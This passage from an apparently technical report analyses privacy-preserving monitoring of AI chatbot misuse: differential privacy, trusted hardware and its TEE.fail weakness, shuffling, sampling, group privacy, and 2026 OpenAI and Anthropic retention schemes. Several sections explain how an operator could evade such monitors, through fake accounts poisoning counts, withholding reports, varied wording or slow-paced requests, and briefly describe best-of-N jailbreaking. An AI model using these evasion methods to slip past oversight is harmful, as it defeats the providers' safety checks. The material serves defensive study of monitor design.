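Someone still has to review that code, because the phone checks only that a program is in the log, not whether it protects privacy. A flawed program would pass this check and might process many uploads before a reviewer noticed the flaw. Google has published instructions for checking the system and has invited outside researchers to do so. Eichner and colleagues say that one expert could review the lowest layer of software in full. The option for demanding workloads also includes the Linux kernel above that layer, which is far too large for one person to review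 in full.

Attestation also covers only the servers, because few phones have suitable hardware and many apps contain proprietary code. Users still have to trust Google about what data the phone collects.

Another gap is that the access policy fixes epsilon, delta and the number of times a program may use an upload, but not the analyst's prompt. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that the noise protects individuals even if an analyst writes a prompt to single someone out. But an analyst could ask how many users discussed a strike or an illness, and people reading the log would not know. This secrecy helps misuse detection, because abusers could learn from a public prompt what the developer was looking for.

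### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed the TEE.fail attack. SecurityWeek reports that it extracts cryptographic keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, including the AMD technology that Recorder uses. The attacker plugs a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple and reports that it takes three minutes, although the attacker must also have compromised the operating system. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

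The need for physical access rules out most outsiders, but not the company that owns the servers, which is the party users shouldn't have to trust. Eichner and colleagues left physical attacks out of their guarantee because such attacks require great sophistication and have no known remedy. TEE.fail greatly weakens the first reason. The hardware still helps, since an employee who wanted to read transcripts would have to tamper with a server instead of running a query.

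An operator can also learn something without breaking in by observing the length of encrypted files, the timing of programs or the pattern of memory use. Google's system does not yet protect against these side channels. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding new side channels and describe a second layer of protection. Phones encrypt their numbers so that the server can add them up without decrypting any of them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to reveal the total with noise added.

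Google built this layer to measure how well the classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content on the phone. This use is closer to misuse detection than Recorder is. But the method only adds numbers, so no model on the server can process a transcript, and the phone has to classify the content itself.

### Mixing the reports

In the shuffle model, each device randomizes its report, and an intermediary called the shuffler strips the identifiers and mixes the reports. No program outside the device needs to read raw data. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) explains why shuffling strengthens privacy. Because every device randomizes, any other user has some chance of sending the report that Alice would have sent. Each such "clone" makes it harder to tell whether Alice's data is among the reports.

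Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2022), in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy*, give a bound on the result. If each of n users has a local epsilon of ε₀, the shuffled reports have a central epsilon of at most

ε = ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1) × (4√(2 ln(4/δ)) / √((e^ε₀ + 1)n) + 4/n)).

They later found an error in the proof, so the formula holds only for certain kinds of local randomization, including Warner's yes/no method.

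With ten million users, a delta of 10⁻⁸ and a local epsilon of 10, the expression in the inner brackets is about 0.000054. Multiplying it by e¹⁰ − 1, or about 22,025, gives 1.19. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives a central epsilon of 0.78, so a local guarantee that is almost worthless on its own becomes a fairly strong central one.

The count also becomes much more accurate. At a local epsilon of 10, a device gives a false answer only about once in 22,000 answers, so ten million users who have never tried the jailbreak produce about 454 false yeses, with a standard deviation of about 21. The table shows the effect for a template the developer has already listed, with an alarm at five standard deviations.

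| Local epsilon | Central epsilon after shuffling | Standard deviation | Day the template is likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 3,030 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 436 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 21 | Four days before day 1 |

If a trusted program added noise once, at an epsilon of 0.78, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 2. Shuffling therefore closes most of the gap between the local and central models.

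Users have to trust the shuffler to hide their identities from the collector. Otherwise, at a local epsilon of 10, a single "yes" would raise the collector's estimate of the chance that its sender tried the jailbreak from 1 in 5,000 to 82%.

They also depend on one another. If the collector invented 9.9 million of the ten million users and knew their answers, each real user would be hidden among only 100,000 people. With that few, the formula applies only to local epsilons up to about 6.5, so it gives no guarantee at 10. A small service has the same problem even when all its users are real.

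### From shuffling to trusted hardware on Google's keyboard

Google has tried both approaches to finding new words on its Gboard keyboard. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that builds words one character at a time from randomized votes. The search involved 15 million users of US English and used a local epsilon of 10, which the same kind of amplification reduced to a central epsilon of 0.315 per contributed word. But a user could contribute 60 words, and for someone who did, the protection weakened to an epsilon of about 19 with a much larger delta.

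The words this search found accounted for 16.8% of the times people typed a word missing from the dictionary. They included "dragonborn", "srry" and "yayyy". A word with fewer than 45 contributions had at most a 5% chance of appearing in the results.

Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that the older method took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users. Google replaced it with a stability-based histogram inside trusted hardware, which found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The new system's epsilon is 1.1 per device per week, compared with the older method's 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual votes. This comparison somewhat overstates the new system's privacy advantage, because the older guarantee holds whatever the server does, while the new one holds only if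 the hardware works. Still, this is better evidence than Recorder that a central threshold finds more unlisted items than local noise does.

### Sampling instead of noise

Random sampling can replace the noise. *Federated Heavy Hitters Discovery with Differential Privacy* (Zhu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for phones in which the server never collects a user's complete item in one step.

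Suppose each phone turns the template it used into a ten-character code. The server picks about 73,000 of the ten million users at random and collects the first character of their codes. It keeps each character that gets at least 13 votes. It then picks another 73,000 users, and those whose codes start with a character it kept send their first two characters. After ten rounds the server has complete codes. By Zhu and colleagues' formulas, this gives a total epsilon of 1 and a delta of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

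An item that only one person holds can never get 13 votes. For a popular item, one more holder barely changes the chance of reaching 13, because the server probably won't pick that person.

On day 1 the template averages about 15 votes per round. It has to reach 13 votes in ten consecutive rounds, and the chance of that is about 3%. On day 2 it averages 29 votes, and the server is almost certain to find it.

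Bharadwaj and Cormode point out that the ten rounds limit what the server sees along the way but don't strengthen the formal privacy guarantee. Their method, which collects complete codes once from a 10% sample, would reveal the template at 250 users, three days before day 1.

The method also publishes counts, which makes the sample size sensitive. If everyone knew that the sample had exactly 100,000 people and the published counts added up to 99,999, they would know that one person had a rare item. Each phone therefore decides at random whether to take part, and phones that stay out can send a meaningless unique vote so that the aggregator can't tell who abstained.

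Zhu and colleagues looked for the 50 most common words outside the dictionary in a sample of six million words from Twitter. At a central epsilon of 1, their method found 65% of them and reported no false ones. A copy of Apple's fragment method, with shuffling added, found 17% to 25%, and up to half of the words it reported were wrong. Zhu and colleagues used an older bound for privacy amplification by shuffling, so the shuffled version would do somewhat better today.

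*Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics* reports the opposite ranking. Its method, which adds local noise, found 3.2 times as many common items as improved versions of the sampling methods. To meet the privacy target, those versions had to sample less than 1% of users, which reduced accuracy more than the local noise did. Bharadwaj and Cormode found that sampling often beat even central noise, but they gave every method the same sample. A developer who can reach all ten million users would do better with central noise.

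Sampled users send true answers, so they have to trust whoever receives them. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding up the answers cryptographically so that the server receives only totals, but users must still trust the server to apply the threshold. Bharadwaj and Cormode suggest applying it in trusted hardware or splitting that step among several servers.

| Method | Central epsilon | Day the template is likely to show | What users have to trust | What leaks if that trust fails |
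|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware, one batch of 100,000 | 1 | 1 or 2 | The chip, the server's physical security and people who check the code | Whole transcripts |
| Shuffled yes/no answers about a listed template | 0.78 | Four days before day 1 | The shuffler, and millions of other users being real | Answers that are almost always true |
| Sampling in ten rounds | 1 | 2 | The server's random choice, secrecy about who took part, and its threshold | True beginnings of codes |
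| Sampling in one round | 1 | Three days before day 1 | The aggregator's secrecy and its threshold | True codes from a tenth of users |

Trusted hardware would expose the most data if it were breached, but it is the only one of these options in which a model on the server reads the text. With shuffling or sampling, the phone has to recognize the template before it reports anything. A small model on a phone may miss a new jailbreak, and the developer could not fix this afterwards by writing a new prompt, as Recorder's analysts can.

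## One group behind many accounts: what correlated behaviour does to the guarantee

Noise, shuffling and trusted hardware each give a guarantee for one person or one conversation. But accounts often behave alike. Their owners may be colleagues working on the same project, or a single operator may run thousands of them. Someone who studies such a group can learn much more than would be expected from the epsilon for one member. A count can reveal a misuse campaign only if many accounts together are visible where one is not, and harmless groups become visible in the same way.

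### Twenty colleagues with one secret

Suppose a company is secretly developing a battery based on an unusual compound. All 20 of its employees ask a chatbot about that compound on the same day, and nobody else does.

In the local model, suppose each employee's device answers a yes/no question about the compound using Warner's spinner at epsilon 1. A single answer reveals little about the employee who sent it, but the true answer is yes for all 20. Someone who knows which reports came from the company can take the majority answer, which is right about 98% of the time, just as with 20 fresh reports from one person. Memoization doesn't prevent this, because each device stores its own independently randomized answer.

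A typical result is 15 yeses and 5 noes, which multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If one company in 5,000 works on such batteries, that result raises the probability for this company from 0.02% to more than 80%.

Someone can pool reports only if they can tell which ones belong together, for example from an email domain or an office network. A shuffler that strips those details protects the company well. With ten million users, it lowers each answer's epsilon from 1 to about 0.007, so the 20 employees together have an epsilon of about 0.14.

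In the central model, the 20 employees can expose the project without anyone pooling anything. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, an item needs about 19 users to reach the threshold, so one with 20 users appears in the day's table 86% of the time. If a model writes the labels, one may name the compound. A competitor who reads the table then learns that somebody is working on the compound, and may guess who.

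### How protection falls with group size

The rule for groups comes from applying the definition of differential privacy repeatedly. Changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from delta. Changing a second person's data can multiply it by e^ε again. For k people, the guarantee becomes

ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Delta grows with the size of the group exactly as the limit on publishing an item with k users did for the table of search queries. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, a group of ten has an epsilon of 10 and a delta of about 0.00013. For a group of 19, delta exceeds 1, so the guarantee gives no protection. The threshold is also about 19. A program can publish an item held by a single group only if the guarantee for that group is very weak.

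Local protection can fall more slowly. Bun and colleagues proved that k people who each have a local epsilon of ε together have, for any chosen δ, an epsilon of at most

ε_k = kε²/2 + ε √(2k ln(1/δ)).

Each device draws its own noise, so the privacy losses partly cancel, as in advanced composition. But the central program draws noise only once for the whole count, and 20 people with the same item all shift that count in the same direction.

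For 100 people at an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 5.8, compared with 10 from simple addition. For the battery company's 20 people at an epsilon of 1, it gives about 33, which is worse than the 20 from addition. At that epsilon, the formula gives a lower figure than addition only for groups of more than about 110 people, and by then both figures are far too high to guarantee much privacy.

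A developer can protect groups by giving each person a smaller epsilon. To give any 20 people a joint epsilon of 1 and a joint delta of 10⁻⁸, the central program needs an epsilon of 0.05 and a delta of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per person. The threshold then rises from 19 users to about 426. In the running example of a jailbreak template whose users double daily, the template would still appear early, two days before day 1 instead of six.

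Protecting a group of 1,000 in the same way would require a threshold of about 25,200 users. The template would not appear until day 5, about when local hashing at epsilon 1 would detect it if it were already on a list.

### One person with many conversations

The same arithmetic applies to one person's conversations when the guarantee covers only a single conversation. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, a Google study, used Urania to analyze 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. Its statistics together have an epsilon of at most 0.04 and a delta of 0, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%.

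For someone with 200 such conversations, the bound is 8, or a factor of about 3,000. At an epsilon of 0.04, the Laplace noise on a count has a scale of 25, which easily hides one conversation. But 200 conversations on the same subject move the count by eight times that scale. People do return to the same subjects, such as an illness, a lawsuit or photos of the same child.

In practice, this person was probably much safer than the bound suggests. The study's randomly drawn conversations contained 5.2 million prompts, while people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's model by May 2026, so most of the person's 200 conversations were probably never in the data. But the formal guarantee is no stronger than the factor of 3,000, and a misuse monitor that reads every conversation wouldn't have the extra protection of random sampling.

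The study also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. This minimum counts conversations rather than people, so one very active user could in principle meet it alone.

A developer can turn a guarantee for conversations into one for accounts by limiting how many conversations each account contributes. With a limit of ten, the bound falls from 8 to 0.4. As with the search logs, the program then ignores most of what the heaviest users do. The limit also doesn't help a person who has 20 accounts, or 20 colleagues with one account each.

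### Does correlation break the promise?

Researchers disagree about whether cases like the battery company show a flaw in differential privacy. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved what they called a no-free-lunch theorem. In *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, Machanavajjhala (2012) summarises the theorem for students: no method can guarantee both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose and what an attacker already knows. He and Kifer then developed Pufferfish, a framework in which the designer states those assumptions, including how different people's data may be related.

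Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, went further and argued that differential privacy assumes people's records are independent. In their simplest example, a program publishes the noisy sum of two people's values, each between 0 and 1. The second value is half the first plus a random amount. If the first value rises from 0 to 1, then on average the second rises by 0.5 and the sum by 1.5. Against an attacker who knows about this connection, the first person's guarantee weakens from ε to 1.5ε.

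They also tested the idea on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. They selected 6,969 users with 47,502 friendships among them, grouped the users by the places they visited most, and added noise to the centres of the groups. An attacker who knew who was friends with whom could infer more about a user's locations than one who treated the users as unrelated.

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal's solution, dependent differential privacy, adds noise according to how strongly people's records are related. An earlier method multiplied the noise by the number of related records, which they found excessive. A later paper, *Dependent differential privacy for correlated data*, shows that ordinary differential privacy with a smaller epsilon achieves the same goal, and that how much smaller epsilon must be depends on the correlation.

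In a comment on Mittal's blog post about this work, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Frank McSherry objected that differential privacy never assumed people's data were independent, and that its guarantee holds whether or not they are. The guarantee is that nothing bad happens to people as a result of taking part. It conceals data that comes from a person, but not everything that other people's data reveals about that person. Mittal replied that this is little comfort when withholding your own data doesn't keep the information private, which is common with genetic and social data.

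McSherry asked what the Gowalla attack should reveal at an epsilon of 0, and Changchang Liu answered that an attacker who knows the relationships still learns something. This answer supports McSherry, because at an epsilon of 0 the published result doesn't depend on the data at all. Whatever the attacker learns must then come from the friendships or other prior knowledge, and no amount of noise in the result could prevent it.

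Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, made McSherry's argument precise by treating ε as a limit on causal effect. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's answer shifts the result by at most ε. Changing Ada's genes could also change Byron's, so it can shift the result by as much as 2ε through both answers. Differential privacy limits the effect of the answer, without assuming anything about how mother and son are related.

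*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* examines the stronger guarantee that critics want, which limits how much anyone's beliefs about a person can change. Ordinary differential privacy provides this guarantee when people's data are independent, but the protection can be much weaker when their data are correlated.

We can test both views on the battery company. If Alice, one of the 20 employees, doesn't ask about the compound that day, the project still has a 62% chance of appearing in the table. If she does ask, the chance is 86%. The chance that it stays out falls from 38% to 14%, which is the factor of e that an epsilon of 1 allows. The guarantee to Alice holds even though her colleagues all sent the same prompt, but the project would probably have appeared without hers.

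The guarantee for one employee sets no useful limit on the effect of the company's decision to develop the battery. That decision caused all 20 prompts, just as Ada's genes affected two answers, and without it the project would have no chance of appearing.

McSherry is therefore right about what the definition promises, as are Tschantz and colleagues. Mittal's warning still matters to anyone who buys a chatbot service for a company, because the buyer could take "differentially private" to mean that the company's secrets are safe. A provider can prevent this misunderstanding by stating whether its epsilon covers a conversation, an account or all of a customer's accounts.

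The two sides also agree on how much noise is needed if all 20 employees always send the same prompt. Dependent differential privacy then needs 20 times the noise, as does ordinary group privacy for 20 people. Dependent differential privacy can use less noise when the employees' prompts are only partly similar, but someone has to know how similar they are. Mittal acknowledges that underestimating this similarity is an unsolved problem. A developer is unlikely to know how similar the prompts are at every customer, so protecting groups of a stated size is the safer choice.

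### One operator with 10,000 accounts

An operator who controls many accounts can make them send false reports as well as behave alike, and a local protocol gives each false report extra weight.

With local hashing at epsilon 1, a report from someone who holds a template supports it half the time, and other reports support it 26.9% of the time. To correct for the noise, the server counts each supporting report as about +3.2 users and every other report as about −1.2. An honest holder sends the two kinds equally often, which averages out to 1. A dishonest account can send a supporting report every time and count as 3.2 users. The general formula is

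weight of a false report = 2e^ε / (e^ε − 1).

At an epsilon of 0.1, each false report counts as 21 users. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, call this a trade-off between privacy and security, because stronger privacy gives each false report more influence. That influence also depends on the protocol. If devices instead name one of 1,000 listed templates directly, a false report at epsilon 1 counts as about 582 users.

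In the running example, local hashing sets off an alarm at about 30,300 users. An operator with 10,000 accounts could make an invented template appear to have 31,600 users, which would probably set off the alarm. Cao and colleagues cite an older study of underground markets, in which phone-verified Google accounts cost $0.03 to $0.50 each. At those prices, 10,000 accounts would cost $300 to $5,000.

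The central table gives each account a weight of only 1, but about 24 accounts are enough to get an invented item into it. It is harder to make the local method report an item that doesn't exist, because its alarm level is so high, but easier to distort its estimate of how large an item is.

Cao and colleagues tested their attack on the prefix-extending search for unlisted items, using one artificial dataset and two real ones. When 5% of users were fake and crafted their reports, they could put ten randomly chosen items among the 15 most common. Fake users who only pretended to hold the items and then followed the protocol got none of the ten into the top 20, even when they made up 10% of users.

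*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that this weakness affects every local protocol that fixes its questions in advance. In any system, m dishonest users out of n can shift an estimated share by m/n by lying about their data, but in a local protocol they can shift it by an amount on the order of m/(εn). Privacy requires each user's report to depend only slightly on their data, so the server has to treat small differences between reports as signs of large differences between users.

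The damage is greater when the server estimates the frequencies of all d possible items at once. The total error can then reach the order of m√d/(εn), ignoring a logarithmic factor. With a million listed templates and an epsilon of 1, about 0.1% of users could make the overall estimate useless. A misuse monitor usually needs only the counts of the most common templates, and for that task Cheu and colleagues found a protocol whose extra error grows only with the logarithm of d.

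Fake users can distort other statistics too. Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, studied questions about ranges, such as how many users sent between 50 and 100 prompts. Their fake users had 5 to 10 times the influence of normal ones, and a common step for cleaning up the results made the attack much stronger. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on averages that work better when epsilon is large, so weakening privacy doesn't necessarily help.

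### Defences against false reports

Cao and colleagues tried three defences. The simplest rescales the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100%. In a test with local hashing, ten promoted items and 5% fake users, the attack raised the items' combined estimated share by 118 percentage points. Rescaling reduced this to 43 points. Rescaling can't protect a list of the most common items, because it leaves the order of the items unchanged.

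The second defence looks for groups of items that too many reports support together. It caught almost all the fake users when the protocol gave each item its own bit and every fake user promoted the same ten items. It failed when the protocol used local hashing and the attacker had ten items to promote, because each fake user promoted a different subset of the ten. The attacker could rarely find a hash function that supported them all. An attacker can create the same effect on purpose by having each account promote only some of the items.

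An operator pushing a single template leaves no such group, so the third defence checks how often reports that support the promoted item also support other items. Fake reports all support the promoted item but support others only by chance, which makes the other items slightly rarer among these reports than they should be. In a test with 10% fake users, correcting the promoted item's estimate after detection removed most of the attack's effect. Detection was less reliable with fewer fake users, and the operator's 10,000 accounts are only 0.1% of ten million.

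*Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites the later defences LDPGuard and LDPRecover. LDPRecover tries to recover the true frequencies after an attack. Other researchers have worked on verifiable randomization, in which a device has to prove that it randomized its answer correctly. Cheu and colleagues suggest enforcing correct randomization with software attestation, or using shuffling or cryptography to get closer to the accuracy of the central model.

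Enforcing correct randomization would reduce the weight of each fake account from 3.2 users to 1, so the operator would need about 30,000 accounts instead of about 9,600 to set off the alarm. But it can't verify that the item being randomized was true.

### Saying nothing

An easier way for an operator to avoid notice is to send no reports. Local collection depends on software running on the user's own device, and someone who runs 10,000 accounts probably uses automated tools rather than the official app. If only those accounts use a certain jailbreak, the local count for it stays at zero apart from noise, and checks on the randomization can't detect the missing reports.

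The accounts can also hide other people's use. If they send only reports that don't support the template, each account subtracts about 1.2 users from the estimate. Suppose 10,000 of the template's 32,000 users on day 5 are the operator's accounts. The other 22,000 users count normally, but the operator's reports subtract about 11,600, so the estimate averages about 10,400 and detection is delayed until day 6.

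In the central model, the provider of an ordinary cloud chatbot already has the prompts, so an operator can't opt out of the count. The operator can still vary the wording, hoping the labelling model will put the accounts' prompts under different labels.

### Which groups to protect

A count is the same whether it comes from 20 colleagues or from 20 accounts that belong to one fraudster, so the developer can choose only which groups the guarantee covers. The table compares three choices for the central program. Each has a joint epsilon of 1 and delta of 10⁻⁸ for whatever it protects, and allows one item per account or customer each day.

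| What the guarantee protects | Threshold | Battery company with 20 accounts | Operator with 10,000 accounts | Doubling template likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 19 accounts | Appears on 86% of days | Appears | Six days before day 1 |
| Any 20 accounts | 426 accounts | Hidden | Appears | Two days before day 1 |
| Everything one customer controls | 19 customers | Hidden | Hidden if the developer links the accounts | Six days before day 1, if each user is a separate customer |

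The middle choice looks best for misuse detection because it hides small teams and still reveals a large operator, with a four-day delay. But it separates them only by size, so a company with 1,000 employees on one secret project would appear in the table, while a fraudster with 100 accounts would not.

Protecting whole customers suits a provider that sells to businesses, because it knows which accounts belong to each one. But as the provider gets better at linking accounts, large operators increasingly disappear from the table, since 10,000 linked accounts count as one customer. Once the accounts are linked, the provider doesn't need the table to find these operators, because 10,000 accounts with the same payment card are already a reason to investigate. That investigation uses account records, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

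## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: tracing misuse by a single customer

Clusters, keywords and noisy tables reveal misuse when many accounts do something similar. They would miss an attack that one customer splits over many requests, each of which looks harmless. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both working on ways to detect such attacks.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together the questions may be preparation for a break-in. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that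 one will work. If each version had a 1% chance of working, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A count of users would rise by only one, because the same attacker sent all 300.

### Linking one customer's requests

Suppose 1 customer in 100,000 is planning a break-in, and such a customer is three times as likely as an ordinary one to send each request in the attack. A single request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to only 3 in 100,000. Ten independent requests multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the chance to 37%. By the same arithmetic, linking many randomized reports about one person's habit reveals the habit. A monitor for attacks split across several requests can't work without this kind of linking, even though it endangers privacy.

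The 37% is probably too high, because real requests aren't independent. A company's own security team may have good reasons to ask all ten questions.

The monitor also has to keep requests for long enough. If the attacker sends one a week, a 30-day window never holds more than five, which raise the chance to only 0.24%.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many business customers had bought access to Claude with zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and replies once it has answered. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and began keeping their prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements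 customers had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. Automated systems check them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open what those systems flag. A tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes most of the data after 30 days, but according to its *API and data retention*, it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

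Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the objections. A company that lets another vendor store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies must also follow rules on who may see certain documents, and they wanted their own trained staff to do any review. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions.

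Anthropic expected this resistance. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company called retention essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not do the same.

### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement for these models less than three months after launching them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. It sends any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

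Anthropic planned to make this broadly available in the fall of 2026 and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until then. Its API documentation, which already covers Fable 5.2, still requires 30-day retention for these models unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception.

Help Net Security points out that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. It also notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the window, so customers can't work out how slowly an attacker would have to move to avoid detection.

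Sending flags to the customer makes sense when an outsider has stolen its credentials or an employee is misusing its account, but if the customer is the attacker, the flags would show it which requests to avoid. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any signal to Anthropic itself, so it's unclear how the company would learn about such a customer.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated review system that looks for patterns across related requests. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, while the customer receives the full alert.

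OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant content. Without that content, OpenAI's staff would have little evidence for judging the appeal, so an innocent customer may have to give up some privacy to show it did nothing wrong.

OpenAI's documentation describes two variants. In Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing, the content stays in storage that the customer sets up and controls. In Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

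The August announcement also described storage at OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. The documentation doesn't specify who holds the keys under Private Retention, and refers readers to an appendix of a technical white paper.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models, with written notice, and to keep their content under Private Retention instead.

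Under that policy, OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. Sampling could be a serious weakness against split attacks, because requests that look harmless individually are unlikely to be flagged. A random 10% sample would have only a 26% chance of including at least two requests from an attack split into ten. OpenAI doesn't give the actual sampling rate.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, under a policy called Safety Retention. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. OpenAI manually reviews images that may show child sexual abuse even under zero retention. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that the early testers include Microsoft and Databricks.

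| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Who at the AI company may read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer's cloud account | Nobody, as a rule |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Nobody, unless the customer shares it |
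| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

### What limited access protects

Restricting what employees can read doesn't stop the company's software from reading it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that this is true of both systems, because a program has to decrypt data to scan it, wherever the data is. The article noted soon after the previews that neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit.

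One way to limit what the software can do is to run it in trusted hardware, as Google does for Recorder. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes this kind of hardware for safety review, along with encryption and remote checks of the running code. It lists appeals and software updates among the challenges. Updates matter a lot for a misuse monitor, because it has to change often and somebody has to check each new version.

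Stored logs also create a legal risk that zero retention avoids. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it never had their data. Neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers.

### Why a useful flag can't be differentially private

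Even with perfect access controls, an alert would still reveal information about a known customer. A severe biology alert about a drug company, for example, could hint at a secret research project, even a legal one. Reducing the alert to a category and a severity makes it less specific. Differential privacy would make it unreliable, and therefore a poor basis for closing an account.

Suppose a program either flags a customer or doesn't, and the guarantee covers everything the customer sends. Leaving delta aside, an attacker's chance of being flagged can be at most e^ε times what it would have been with harmless traffic. If the program flags 1 in 10,000 harmless customers by mistake, then at an epsilon of 1 it can flag at most 2.7 in 10,000 attackers. To catch 90% of attackers at the same rate of false alarms, epsilon would have to be at least

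ln(0.9 / 0.0001) = 9.1.

A better classifier can't get around this, because the limit follows from the definition of differential privacy.

If the guarantee covered only single requests, the program could flag an account that sent 300 versions of a jailbreak. But at an epsilon of 1 per request, the customer's total epsilon would be 300, which is almost no protection.

### Attacks that fit no category

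OpenAI's signal indicates the type of activity. If the types come from a fixed list, a new kind of attack can be reported to OpenAI only under an existing type or as "other". Either the automated review or the customer would have to identify it as new while the content is still available.

The automated review might be able to detect new misuse. Anthropic wants to catch stolen credentials by detecting abnormal behaviour, which requires knowing what is normal for a customer but doesn't require a list of attacks. A model that reads linked requests might also recognize a plan it has never seen. Neither company's announcement includes test results, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

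A customer's security staff could recognize an unfamiliar attack from a full alert, but only if the review raised one. They also can't see whether the same attack is happening at other companies. Under Anthropic's original rule, its reviewers could open flagged content from many customers and notice what the cases had in common.

Staff could also use consumer chats, where a new jailbreak may well appear first. If they find one there, they could write a detection rule and run it on the stored window of business traffic. RAPPOR's server can similarly test new candidates against old reports.

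### Counting across customers

A noisy count could show that the same unfamiliar pattern was appearing at many companies. Each customer's automated review would send labels for unusual activity to a central program, which could run in trusted hardware. That program would publish a thresholded table like the one for search queries, but with counts of customers instead of users. With ten labels per customer per day, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸, the threshold would be about 201 customers.

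In the running example of a jailbreak whose use doubles daily, suppose the ten million users work for 20,000 customers with 500 users each, and the jailbreak spreads among them at random. Its label would probably appear three days before day 1, when 250 people at almost as many companies would be using it. The guarantee would cover everything a customer's employees did that day, so it would also hide the battery company's project.

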